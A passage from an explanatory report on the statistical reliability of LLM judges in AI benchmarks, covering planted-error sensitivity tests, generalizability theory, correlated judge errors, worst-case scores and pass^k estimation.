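Dose errors suit this test because their size can be expressed as a number. Suppose the hospital's team takes 100 good replies that state a dose and raises the dose by different amounts.

| Version of the reply | Replies the judge fails, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Harmless rewording | 5 |
| Dose 25% too high | 14 |
| Dose twice too high | 61 |
| Dose five times too high | 93 |
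| Dose ten times too high | 98 |

The team plots the detection rate against the size of the error to find the error size at which detection reaches a chosen level, such as 90%. Here that size is between a twofold and a fivefold overdose. Twice the right dose of some drugs is already dangerous, so this judge should not be the only check on doses.

Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, built a similar scale for judges that compare two answers, with one answer meeting one to five more requirements than the other. With a gap of one requirement, Llama 3.1 8B picked the better answer 61% of the time, Qwen2.5 32B 94% and Qwen2.5 14B 100%. All three reached 100% with a gap of five. But Qwen2.5 14B almost never declared a tie, even when that was the right verdict. It named a winner in 99% of the comparisons where both answers met the same requirements.

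Medical laboratories have a standard way to find the smallest amount of a substance that a test can detect. Armbruster and Pry (2008), in *Limit of Blank, Limit of Detection and Limit of Quantitation*, start with blank samples, which contain none of it:

limit of blank = mean of blanks + 1.645 × standard deviation of blanks

If the results follow a normal distribution, 95% of blanks fall below this limit. The limit of detection is the lowest concentration that the laboratory can reliably tell apart from a blank:

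limit of detection = limit of blank + 1.645 × standard deviation of low-concentration samples

At that concentration, 95% of results exceed the limit of blank.

For a judge that scores answers out of 100, harmless edits can serve as the blanks. Suppose they lower the score by 0.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The limit of blank is then a drop of 0.5 + 1.645 × 2 = 3.8 points. If the drops caused by small planted errors have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the limit of detection is 3.8 + 1.645 × 2.5 = 7.9 points. An error must lower an answer's score by 7.9 points on average before a single grading will reliably detect it.

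Laboratories base these limits on many measurements. In *Development and preliminary evaluation toward a new tuberculosis treatment monitoring tool*, researchers took 120 measurements of blank sputum and 120 of sputum with a small amount of a bacterial molecule added. They spread the measurements over several days, two batches of reagents and two machines.

### Responsiveness and ceiling effects

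In health research, responsiveness is an instrument's ability to detect real change over time. A pain questionnaire is responsive if its scores improve when patients' pain eases. Likewise, a benchmark is responsive if a model's score rises when the model gets better and falls when the model gets worse.

A judge with low sensitivity makes a benchmark less responsive. With pass/fail verdicts, the average measured difference between two models is:

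measured difference = true difference × (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

The detection rate is the share of bad answers that the judge marks as failing, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good answers that it marks as failing. The formula assumes both rates are the same for the two models.

Suppose an update makes the hospital's assistant give twice the right dose in an extra 5% of its replies. The judge fails 61% of such replies and 5% of good ones, so on average the score falls by only 5 × (0.61 − 0.05) = 2.8 points. The smallest detectable difference in the earlier example was 4.2 points, so the team would probably miss the decline. With a perfect judge, the score would fall by 5 points on average, and the team would have a better-than-even chance of detecting the decline.

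A score also cannot show improvement once it reaches the top of its scale, which is called a ceiling effect. If a judge gives 60% of answers 5 out of 5, an update that makes every answer one point better can raise the average score by at most 0.4. Similarly, a floor effect hides declines because an answer with the lowest score cannot be marked down further. Hassell and colleagues therefore plant errors only in answers that the judge has scored above the minimum.

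Pass/fail verdicts have a ceiling too. An error that makes an excellent answer barely adequate doesn't change the verdict, because both answers pass. The team can plant errors in answers just above the pass mark, or ask the judge for a finer score during the test. If the leading models all score near 100% on a benchmark, rerunning it will not help, and it needs harder items.

### Planted errors in 1,884 answers

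In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) found that LLM judges often missed deliberate drops in answer quality. They had GPT-4 Turbo write answers and then add errors of 22 kinds, such as wrong names, missing facts and faulty calculations. Reviewers checked every faulty version and kept only those that deserved a lower score. The final set had 1,884 faulty answers and 516 with harmless edits.

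Even with the best models and prompts, judges missed more than half the errors on average. The table shows GPT-4 Turbo's results when it scored one answer at a time and explained each score.

| Score unchanged after the edit | Simple instructions | With a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in long-form writing | 57% | 85% |
| Factual errors | 54% | 73% |
| Failures to follow instructions | 57% | 80% |
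| Reasoning errors | 25% | 33% |
| Harmless edits | 71% | 96% |

The rubric made the judge's scores much steadier on harmless edits, but it also made the judge miss more errors of every kind. This may be partly because the rubric allowed only scores from 1 to 3. Widening the scale to 1 to 5 helped slightly.

Sometimes the judge described the error in its explanation but did not change the score. Ghafouri saw the same thing two years later with newer models. Of the 40 explanations she reviewed for "safe" verdicts, 9 noted that a reported value contradicted the patient's record. Clearer instructions about what counts as a fail may be enough to fix such cases.

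### The trade-off between invariance and sensitivity

A judge that needs more evidence before it changes a verdict will ignore more harmless edits, but also more real errors. In the example with scores out of 100, the team counts any drop above 3.8 points as a detection, and 5% of harmless edits cause a false alarm. Raising the threshold to 6 points reduces false alarms to about 0.3%, but the judge then catches only 78% of the errors that lower the score by 7.9 points on average, down from 95%.

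Strict instructions can have the same effect. Usami and colleagues told Qwen2.5 32B to apply a stricter standard before naming a winner. When two answers met the same requirements, it went from naming a winner 26% of the time to never doing so. But when the answers differed by one requirement, it detected the gap only 50% of the time, down from 94%, because it now called many of those pairs ties.

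On a separate set of 102 pairs from RewardBench 2, the strict instructions cut the same judge's wrong choices from 35 to 16 out of 204 comparisons but raised its ties from 1 to 67. A team that sends ties to a human reviewer might welcome this change, but a team that needs a winner every time would have no verdict in a third of comparisons. Two newer judges lost only one to two and a half percentage points of accuracy under the strict instructions, so the loss varies a good deal between judges.

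### RAND's Judge Reliability Harness

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a free program from RAND, an American research institute, that runs both kinds of test on any LLM judge.

| Test | What the program does | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Label flip | Rewrites an answer so that its correct verdict is reversed | Verdict changes |
| Format | Adds blank lines, spaces or indentation | Verdict stays |
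| Paraphrase | Rewords the answer | Verdict stays |
| Verbosity | Lengthens or shortens the answer | Verdict stays |
| Repeat | Submits identical copies | Verdict stays |
| Graded answers | Writes an answer for each level of the scale | Score matches the level |
| Planted violation | Edits an agent's transcript so that it breaks the rubric | Fail |
| Corrected transcript | Edits an agent's transcript so that it meets the rubric | Pass |

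One language model writes the edits and another can check them. A person can then accept, change or reject each one.

The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick on four benchmarks. FORTRESS covers misuse that threatens public safety, HarmBench covers harmful content, and PERSUADE consists of school essays scored from 1 to 6. For AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, the researchers replaced Sonnet 4.5 with Opus 4.5 because Sonnet's scores often contradicted its written reasoning.

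No judge did well on every test. On FORTRESS, the judges averaged 83% on the repeat test but only 50% on label flips, where individual judges scored between 30% and 70%. On HarmBench, the judges averaged 63% on label flips.

Dev and colleagues conclude that formatting disrupts judges more than changes in wording do. The PERSUADE results support this only weakly. The three format tests averaged 35%, 40% and 52.5%, but the repeat test, which changes nothing, gave 37.5%. The low format scores may therefore have little to do with formatting.

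In the test on agent transcripts, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 93.75% of the corrected transcripts but only 68.75% of the planted violations. The other three judges each caught 87.5% of the violations. A safety team might conclude that Opus 4.5 is a dangerous choice of judge because it misses more violations than the others.

There were only sixteen transcripts of each kind, so each verdict moves a result by 6.25 points. The two percentages for Opus represent 15 and 11 correct verdicts. The 95% interval for its detection of violations runs from about 44% to 86%, and a judge equally good at both tasks would show a gap this wide about 17% of the time. The other benchmarks generally had ten items per test, so each verdict moves a result by 10 points, though HarmBench's results come in fifteenths, so some of its tests must have had more. The researchers call their experiments preliminary, and the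 results are too weak to justify rejecting a judge without running a larger test.

Tests that plant errors often use small samples. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) compared how well AI judges and people noticed planted sound defects, using at most eight clips per comparison. It found no significant difference in 41 of 48 comparisons, which the paper rightly attributes to the sample size. A team needs about 60 planted errors per judge to have an 80% chance of telling apart a judge that catches 90% of errors from one that catches 70%.

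Human checking can also take a lot of work. In the harness study, people had to edit 14 of the 16 transcripts with planted violations, compared with 2 of the 16 corrected ones, mainly because GPT-4o, the model that wrote the edits, had safety training that limited its ability to write violations. Without the human edits, some of the transcripts meant to contain violations might have had none, and a judge would have been right to pass them.

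### Sentences that claim too much

Chen and colleagues tested much smaller changes than a label flip. Their single criterion was whether a scientific sentence claims more than its evidence supports. Some edits widened a claim's scope, for example from one river basin to all basins. Others made the claim sound more certain, for example by removing "may". The harmless edits changed the formatting, formality or clause order.

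The researchers used separate families of models to write the edits, check them and judge the sentences. Three people then labelled all 478 pairs without knowing which sentence was the original, and any two of them agreed about 85% of the time. The final test had 246 edits that should change the verdict and 96 that should not. The researchers dropped two kinds of "harmless" edit that lengthened the sentence, because the labellers disagreed too often about whether the extra words changed the claim.

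Each of the seven judges gave a numerical grade, and the researchers set the cut-off that turned it into a verdict. They chose a cut-off for each judge at which at least 90% of harmless edits left the verdict unchanged. The averages were:

- **Invariance:** 94.5% of harmless edits left the verdict unchanged.
- **Sensitivity:** 31.9% of the edits that should have changed the verdict did so.

Since 5.5% of verdicts changed even after harmless edits, the real changes account for only about 26 of those 31.9 points.

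All seven judges caught edits that widened a claim's scope more often than edits that made it more certain, with average detection rates of 38.3% and 26.2%. They caught 44.5% of the edits that strengthened a quantifier, such as "some" to "all", but only 21.0% of those that removed a hedge. In medical advice, removing a hedge could turn "may be safe" into "is safe".

Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest sensitivity, 56.1%, with an invariance of 91.7%. Llama 4 Scout had the lowest, 9.3%, but its invariance was 97.9%, so part of the gap may come from a stricter cut-off. Some judges' grades clustered on a few values, which left few usable cut-offs (only two for GLM-4.7 Flash) for matching the judges more closely.

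Doddapaneni and colleagues tested both harmless and harmful edits two years before Chen and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had measured whether a judge's scores change when they should. The newer study adds a comparison of judges at similar levels of invariance, so that a judge cannot look sensitive merely by changing its verdict often.

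## Separating the sources of error and deciding what to repeat

A team that wants a more precise score can add items or judges, try several wordings of the judge's instructions, or run everything again. Each option costs money and reduces a different part of the error. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, helps the team choose by splitting the error into variance components, each the variation in scores that comes from one source. Classical test theory, as *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) points out, has only a single error term.

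The method starts with a generalizability study, in which the team varies several conditions at once and estimates how much variance comes from each. In a decision study, the team then puts those estimates into a formula that predicts the error of designs it has not tried. This second step is only arithmetic, so the team can compare hundreds of designs before paying to run one.

A pilot study works best when every judge grades every item under every wording. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) suggests using at least 30 items, three wordings and five repeats, or at least 450 gradings per judge. The pilot needs at least two judges to measure how much judges differ.

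### The formula and a worked example

For a model's mean score, with one wording of the instructions, the formula has three terms:

error variance = item variance / items + model-by-judge variance / judges + residual variance / (items × judges × runs)

The standard error is the square root of the total. In this example, scores run from 0 to 1, so 0.01 is one point out of 100.

| Component | What it measures | Value |
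|---|---|---|
| Item variance | How much the model's expected score differs from one item to another | 0.20 |
| Model-by-judge variance | How much judges differ in their treatment of this model, apart from their general leniency | 0.0004 |
| Residual variance | Everything else, mainly changes when the same judge grades the same item again | 0.05 |

If the team also varies the instructions, the formula gains a term for them: prompt variance divided by the number of wordings.

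The team estimates the model-by-judge variance by comparing the judges' averages. Suppose four judges grade the same 500 items, and their averages for the model are 69%, 71%, 73% and 74% after the team subtracts each judge's general leniency. The variance of these averages is about 0.0005. The residual variance would account for 0.05 / 500 = 0.0001 of that, leaving 0.0004 for real differences between judges. Four judges give only a rough estimate, and the true figure could easily be several times larger.

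The formula treats the judges as independent draws from a large pool. It gives these results for five designs:

| Items | Judges | Runs | Item term | Judge term | Residual term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 1 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.0001 | 0.030 |
| 500 | 1 | 5 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.00002 | 0.029 |
| 500 | 4 | 1 | 0.0004 | 0.0001 | 0.000025 | 0.023 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 0.000025 | 0.023 |
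| 2,000 | 4 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.000006 | 0.014 |

Five runs cost five times as much as one and barely reduce the error, because the residual was only a small part of it. They may help even less than the table shows. For example, if one judge always fails answers that say "sparingly" and another always passes them, that disagreement is part of the residual, but rerunning the judges doesn't reduce it.

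Adding three judges reduces the error as much as adding 1,500 items. Both designs need 2,000 gradings, but the larger benchmark also needs 1,500 new questions and a model answer to each.

Adding items does not reduce the judge's share of the error, because the number of items does not appear in that term. Suppose a judge favors the model's writing style and scores it two points too high on average. The model's average score will be about two points too high whether the benchmark has 500 items or 50,000. Extra items only measure this judge's opinion of the model more precisely. With one judge, the standard error can't fall below √0.0004 = 0.020. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, likewise warns that adding items does not fix disagreement between raters.

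The formula leaves out the judges' general leniency, which cancels when the same judges grade both models. A team comparing a model's score with a fixed pass mark should add the variance of that leniency to the judge term.

### Why ordinary confidence intervals get worse with more data

The usual 95% confidence interval for a benchmark score comes from the spread of the item scores divided by the square root of the number of items. It covers the item and residual terms but leaves out the judge. As the number of items grows, the interval shrinks towards zero while the judge's error stays the same size. In the worked example, this is how often the interval contains the model's true score:

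| Items | Ordinary standard error | Full standard error | Intervals that contain the true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.054 | 93% |
| 500 | 0.022 | 0.030 | 86% |
| 2,000 | 0.011 | 0.023 | 66% |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.021 | 37% |

Messing found the same pattern in simulations where ordinary intervals did not account for the choice of prompt, temperature and judge. In an earlier version of the paper, the intervals contained the true value 45% of the time with 20 items and 5% of the time with 2,000. These percentages do not describe a typical benchmark, because Messing had enlarged some of the omitted components to make the effect easy to see.

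The results on real data are less extreme but still serious. In Messing's studies of safety and political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. On votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers, the ordinary confidence intervals again became less trustworthy as the data grew, while the corrected ones kept their 95% coverage.

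Messing's corrected intervals are too wide if a team only wants to know what result one fixed panel of judges would give. They contain that result 99% to 100% of the time.

### The largest source of error differs between benchmarks

Messing's safety study used 141 answers from four models to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences between the three judges accounted for 43.8% of the error variance, and another 16.7% came from judges disagreeing about particular answers. The wording of the instructions had almost no overall effect (under 0.5%), but it affected some judges more than others, which added 12.4%.

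Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Five wordings, three judges and eight repeats would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. A team with no extra money could lower the error by 9% by using fewer items and more judges.

The result was very different for MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that has an answer key and so needs no judge. About 80% of the error variance came from the questions and only 2.7% from the wording of the prompt. The best plan was to use every available question before averaging over several wordings. At larger budgets, this roughly halved the error compared with using a single wording.

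A team therefore can't reuse another benchmark's plan. In Ayyagari's reruns, for instance, the choice of questions caused nearly all the uncertainty about neighbouring ranks, so running the judge more times would have barely reduced it.

### Deciding what the score should apply to

Whether a source of variation counts as error depends on what the team wants to conclude. A 2026 report from NIST, the US standards institute, applies this to benchmark questions by defining two kinds of accuracy (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, NIST AI 800-3). Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the exact questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is its performance on all similar questions.

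In the worked example, if only those 500 questions matter, the item term disappears and the standard error falls from 0.030 to √(0.0004 + 0.0001) = 0.022. Few people care only about 500 particular questions, though. The hospital wants to know how its assistant will answer patients, so it needs the larger figure, 0.030.

Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on the benchmarks GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. They used generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each language model's ability and each question's difficulty together from all the results. For generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on the wider population of questions that a benchmark represents, the mixed models gave similar scores to simple averages but with narrower confidence intervals. Some pairs of language models differed significantly in accuracy on the benchmark's own questions but not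 in generalized accuracy.

The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about the data, some of which a tester can check with the method. The method can also show differences that don't appear in an average score. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the research, compares two BIG-Bench Hard tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about simple tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question, but some questions were much harder than others. On logic problems, difficulty varied less, and the models more often gave different answers to the same question. Repeat runs would therefore be more useful for the logic problems, and extra questions would be more useful for the table problems.

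The same choice arises with AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22 agent benchmarks. Each model ran in a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and turns its output into actions. Reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for rankings of model and scaffold combinations. It was lower for rankings of the models themselves, from 0.148 to 0.841, because some models do better with one scaffold than another.

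A single scaffold causes the same problem as a single judge. If it suits one model better than another, adding tasks won't remove that advantage. Hardy and colleagues calculated that even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the predicted reliability of a ranking across varied tasks from 0.44 to 0.75.

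### How many items a judge-scored benchmark needs

In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) estimated these components for several well-known benchmarks. Nine judges graded answers from 42 systems (14 models with three prompt setups each) three times on a scale from 0 to 5. The first attempt at the repeats failed because 99.8% of them were cached copies.

The smallest detectable difference follows from the earlier formula, with the square root of the error variance as the standard error. The error variance here leaves out the general difficulty of the items, which is the same for both systems. With one judge and one run, the smallest detectable difference on MT-Bench was 0.63 points for 30 questions and 0.54 for all 80. The variances that Anand reports imply roughly these numbers of questions for other differences:

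| Difference to detect (0–5 scale) | 1 judge | 2 judges | 4 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 40 | under 20 | under 20 |
| 0.50 | 200 | 25 | under 20 |
| 0.40 | no number is enough | 75 | 30 |
| 0.28 | no number is enough | no number is enough | 130 |

A true difference as large as the one in the table has a 50% chance of being detected. It must be about 1.4 times as large to have an 80% chance.

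Published improvements are often smaller than this. Anand collected 60 improvements from papers that used similar scales and found a median of 0.28 points. All 17 measured on MT-Bench were below its smallest detectable difference of 0.54 points.

The 17 improvements could still be real, and the table may be too pessimistic for many of them, for two reasons. First, Anand's nine judges included an outdated model and a deliberately weak one, which increased the disagreement. Second, the formula assumes that a judge's errors on the two systems are independent. Many papers compare a model with a slightly modified version of itself, and a judge that likes the style of one will probably like the style of the other, so much of the judge's error would cancel.

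Anand also reports the generalizability coefficient, this theory's counterpart of the intraclass correlation. With one judge, adding items cannot raise the coefficient above a certain ceiling. On MT-Bench, that ceiling was 0.600 with all nine judges in the pool and 0.798 with only the six current ones. A published coefficient therefore means little without a list of the judges it covers.

Better instructions can improve reliability as much as adding judges does. Anand first used a general rubric, then switched to MT-Bench's own instructions, which have a scale from 1 to 10 and supply reference answers for some questions. With 30 questions, the number of judges needed to reach a coefficient of 0.80 fell from 18 to 3. Under MT-Bench's instructions, two judges with 30 questions reached a coefficient of 0.75, the same as one judge with 77 questions. One judge could not reach 0.80 with any number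 of questions.

Asking judges which of two answers is better, instead of asking for a score, raised the ceiling to 0.986. The ceiling was this high partly because the systems differed so much, with win rates from 10% to 87%, so it doesn't establish that one judge is enough. Close competitors remained hard to separate with one judge, since the smallest detectable difference in win rate was 10.1 percentage points for 500 questions and 9.8 for 805. A second judge lowered it to 7.5 and 7.1, so adding a judge helped far more than adding 305 questions. These figures are less certain than the others because they come from only 11 systems and four judges.

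Anand then calculated how best to use a fixed number of gradings on MT-Bench questions. The best design was 30 questions and four judges for 120 gradings, and 108 questions and ten judges for 1,080. A single run was best at every total. The calculation counts only gradings, not the work of writing questions, so a team that has to write its own would do better with somewhat fewer questions and more judges.

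### Judges that make the same mistakes

All these calculations treat judges as independent draws from a pool. If every judge in the study overrates a model's style by three points, the model-by-judge variance is zero and the formula includes those points in the model's true score. Adding judges of the same kind would not reveal the error.

Yang and colleagues tested Qwen3 and MiniMax models as judges and found that repeated votes by Qwen3 barely improved its accuracy. On LLMBar, the correlation between errors in repeated votes by the same judge was 0.66 to 0.71. If a judge is right 80% of the time and its votes are independent, the majority of five votes would be right 94% of the time. With a correlation of 0.7, the formula Yang and colleagues used gives only 81%.

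Predictions that assumed independent votes were typically wrong by 7.8 percentage points on LLMBar and 9.3 on PandaLM, another set of paired answers. The corrected formula, which allows for correlation between votes, reduced these errors to 0.8 and 0.4 points. These predictions were for repeated votes by one judge, but panels of different models also did worse than independent voters would have.

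Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much different models' errors overlap. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 1,000 items, the correct answer was the majority choice of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is:

effective votes = judges / (1 + (judges − 1) × average correlation between their errors)

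The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with about 94% for a panel of equally accurate but independent judges. The best single judge, Qwen3 32B, scored 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Even unanimous verdicts were wrong about 9% of the time.

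A panel can still help a team that has no human grades to identify the best judge. The nine judges averaged about 67.5% on their own, and their majority vote scored 4.5 points higher. Some of the errors they shared may also be defensible readings, because people disagreed on many of Kohli's items and a judge that sided with a reasonable minority was counted as wrong. But the panel was worth only 2.0 votes on RewardBench too, where the task was to pick the better of two answers.

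Judges from different companies can still make the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open-weight judges provided only as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones, and differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. A significance test that counts every vote as a separate observation will therefore exaggerate the evidence. If ten judges compare the same 100 pairs of answers, the test should treat the 1,000 votes as 100 observations.

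In the worked example, suppose the judges' errors about a model are as strongly correlated as the errors Kohli measured on single items. Differences between judges then account for only 60.9% of the judge variance, and the other 39.1% comes from errors the judges share. If the first part is 0.0004, the shared part is 0.0004 × 0.391 / 0.609 = 0.00026, and adding more similar judges does not reduce it.

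| Design (500 items, one run) | Standard error if judges are independent | Standard error with shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 judge | 0.030 | 0.034 |
| 4 judges | 0.023 | 0.028 |

In Anand's work, reliability improved faster than accuracy on SummEval, a set of summaries graded by experts. Going from one judge and 10 items to nine judges and 50 items raised the generalizability coefficient from 0.71 to 0.96. The correlation between the judges' and experts' rankings of the systems rose only from 0.60 to 0.71, and the last few increases in size did not improve it.

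Kohli tried more sophisticated ways of combining votes, such as giving better judges more weight and estimating each judge's typical mistakes, but these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voters. Five judges already supplied an average of 1.96 effective votes, and the other four added only 0.22. A team can measure the correlation between its own judges' errors by having them grade a few hundred answers that people have already graded.

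## Reporting the worst case as well as the average

If a fifth of a benchmark's questions are about children, a hospital AI assistant that passes 90% of all the questions might pass 97% of those about adults but only 62% of those about children. Adding more questions and judges would make the 90% more precise but wouldn't reveal this gap. A worst-case score is the least favourable result over a stated set of repeats, conditions or groups. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI bodies, lists average accuracy as suitable for measuring typical performance and worst-case statistics as suitable for assessing risk.

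### The model's worst performance and the evaluator's worst error

The tested model and the evaluator each have a worst case, and a team should look for them separately.

| Worst over | Tested model | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats | Fails a task on at least one of several attempts | Passes a bad answer on at least one of several gradings |
| Equivalent prompts | Lowest score over rewordings of the same questions | Largest error over rewordings of the judge's instructions |
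| Groups of items | Lowest-scoring topic, language or patient group | Topic or kind of mistake that it misses most often |
| Judges | Does not apply, because a new judge does not change the answers | Largest error by any judge on the panel |

To find an evaluator's worst error, testers need answers whose correct verdict is known, such as expert-graded answers or answers with planted errors. Yorke's comparison of judge setups had no such answers.

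A large evaluator error can hide the model's worst performance. Suppose the assistant gives a dose 25% too high in a fifth of its replies about children. In the earlier example, the hospital's judge failed 14% of replies with that error and 5% of good ones. At those rates, it will fail 0.2 × 14% + 0.8 × 5% = 6.8% of the replies about children, so the assistant will score 93% when it should score 80%. If it scores 90% on everything else, its worst topic will look like its best. Experts should therefore regrade a sample from every group, including those with high scores. These tests can still miss errors caused by answers written to mislead the judge.

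### The unfavourable direction depends on the claim

If a developer claims that a model works dependably, the worst result is its lowest score. If the claim is that the model cannot do a dangerous task, such as breaking into a computer network, the worst result is the highest score anyone can get from it. The evaluator's most harmful error is passing a bad answer in the first case and failing to recognize a successful attack in the second.

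A low score on a dangerous task is weak evidence that a model lacks the ability if nobody tried hard to raise the score. NAAIMES warns that a test under default settings can miss abilities the model has, and it describes how to adjust prompts and settings to bring them out. When a leading model scores zero across many attempts at a task, the task itself is usually broken, according to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. Anthropic recommends keeping a known working solution for each task to show that it can be solved.

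Even on a sound task, zero successes leave room for doubt. If n independent attempts all fail, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If every attempt fails, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is 26% after ten attempts and 3% after a hundred. At a success rate of 3%, someone who made another hundred attempts would succeed at least once about 95% of the time.

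### pass^k and pass@k

When a model attempts each task k times, pass@k is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. pass@k comes from tests of code generation. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed pass^k in *τ-bench*, which tests AI agents that serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline, where every customer expects the right result the first time.

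If the model has a chance p of succeeding at a task, and the attempts are independent:

pass^k = p^k

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The benchmark's figure is the average over all its tasks. Three models with the same average score of 70% can have very different results:

| Model | pass^5 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|
| Has a 70% chance on every task | 17% | 99.8% |
| Always solves 40% of tasks and has a 50% chance on the rest | 42% | 98% |
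| Always solves the same 70% of tasks | 70% | 70% |

The third model is much easier to use safely, because its owner can find the tasks it fails and send them to a person.

GPT-4o, one of the best models at the time, succeeded on about 61% of the shop tasks in a single attempt, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. Its pass^8 would have been 2% if it had a 61% chance of solving every task, and 61% if it had always solved the same tasks. It must therefore have solved some tasks reliably and others inconsistently.

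Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for agents that must be consistent. Pass@k is the cautious choice for testing a claim that a model cannot do something dangerous, because an attacker can keep trying. However, *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that pass@k neither predicts nor sets an upper bound on what the model could do after further training.

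Many papers report neither figure. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes the common practice of reporting only the single-attempt score, too often from one run. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents, reports the average, pass@k and pass^k together. HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, does something similar for graded answers by reporting the worst of k attempts.

When tasks have graded scores, pass^k also depends on the pass mark. *Claw-Eval* sets it at 0.75 and checks how the ranking by pass^3 changes with other marks. With marks between 0.70 and 0.80, the rankings stay close to the original (a correlation of at least 0.89, where 1 means an identical order), but at 0.90 the correlation falls to 0.74. The written test plan should therefore include the pass mark.

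### Estimating pass^k from a limited number of runs

Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k for a task by counting sets of runs. If c of n runs succeed:

estimated pass^k = number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes / number of ways to choose k runs from all n

If an agent succeeds in eight of ten runs, 28 of the 45 possible pairs of runs contain no failure, so the estimate of pass^2 is 62%. This estimator is right on average, but it becomes very unstable when k is close to n. *AgentWorld* (2026) uses the same ten runs to estimate pass^8. Only one of the 45 possible sets of eight runs contains no failure, which gives 2.2%, and the paper takes this as the chance that eight users in a row will all have a good experience. If the agent's true success rate is 80%, that chance is 17%. One more success would have raised the estimate to 20%, and one fewer would have lowered it to zero. Averaging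 over many tasks reduces this instability, but a figure for a single task needs far more than k runs.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran 507 business tasks 20 times each and used a simpler formula, (c/n)^k. Its estimates vary less but are too high on average, because overestimating the success rate raises the result more than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. For a task with a true success rate of 70%, pass^5 is 17%, but the simpler formula gives an average of 20% with 20 runs and 31% with five. Two teams with identical data can publish different values of pass^k, so each should state its formula and the number of runs.

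### Why the lowest of several scores is too low

Suppose a model's true score is 80 under each of ten wordings of the questions, and each measured score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The lowest measured score will be about 77 on average, because taking the minimum selects the score that chance lowered most. This looks like a weakness in one wording, although none exists. The bias grows with the number of conditions.

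| Conditions tested, with no real difference | Average shortfall of the lowest score |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 points |
| 5 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 3.1 points |
| 30 | 4.1 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points |

The highest score is too high by the same amounts. A team that tries thirty prompts to bring out a dangerous ability and reports the best prompt's score will, on average, overstate how well that prompt works.

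Small groups make the problem worse. If the hospital splits its 200 questions into ten topics of 20, and the assistant has an 80% chance of passing each question, its lowest topic score will average about 66%. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) showed in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that common measures of the gap between groups, including the largest difference from the average, tend to overstate the gap for the same reason. In a standard dataset on income, some groups defined by race and gender have fewer than 50 members, and many groups defined by race and ten-year age band have only one. Leaving out small groups would avoid the noise but also exclude people a fairness test is supposed to protect.

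Lum and colleagues propose measuring the spread between groups with a correction for noise:

true variance between groups = variance of the measured scores − average squared standard error

If ten measured scores have a variance of 5.5 and each has a standard error of 2, the estimated true variance is 5.5 − 4 = 1.5. The true scores would have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, compared with 2.3 for the measured scores. Lum and colleagues also found that ordinary bootstrap intervals often miss the true spread because resampling adds further noise, so their full method makes a second correction.

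### Comparing the remedies

Fixing the conditions in advance stops a team from dropping a prompt after seeing its low score. NAAIMES recommends this kind of preregistration. Preregistration also fixes the number of conditions, so readers can estimate how large the bias in the minimum score could be, though it does not remove that bias.

**Measuring the worst condition again** with fresh data removes the bad luck that made it look worst. But if the team picked the wrong condition, the new score won't measure the real worst case. The table shows the average results for ten conditions, again with a standard error of 2 points.

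| True scores | True worst | Lowest first score | Same condition measured again |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten are 80 | 80 | 76.9 | 80.0 |
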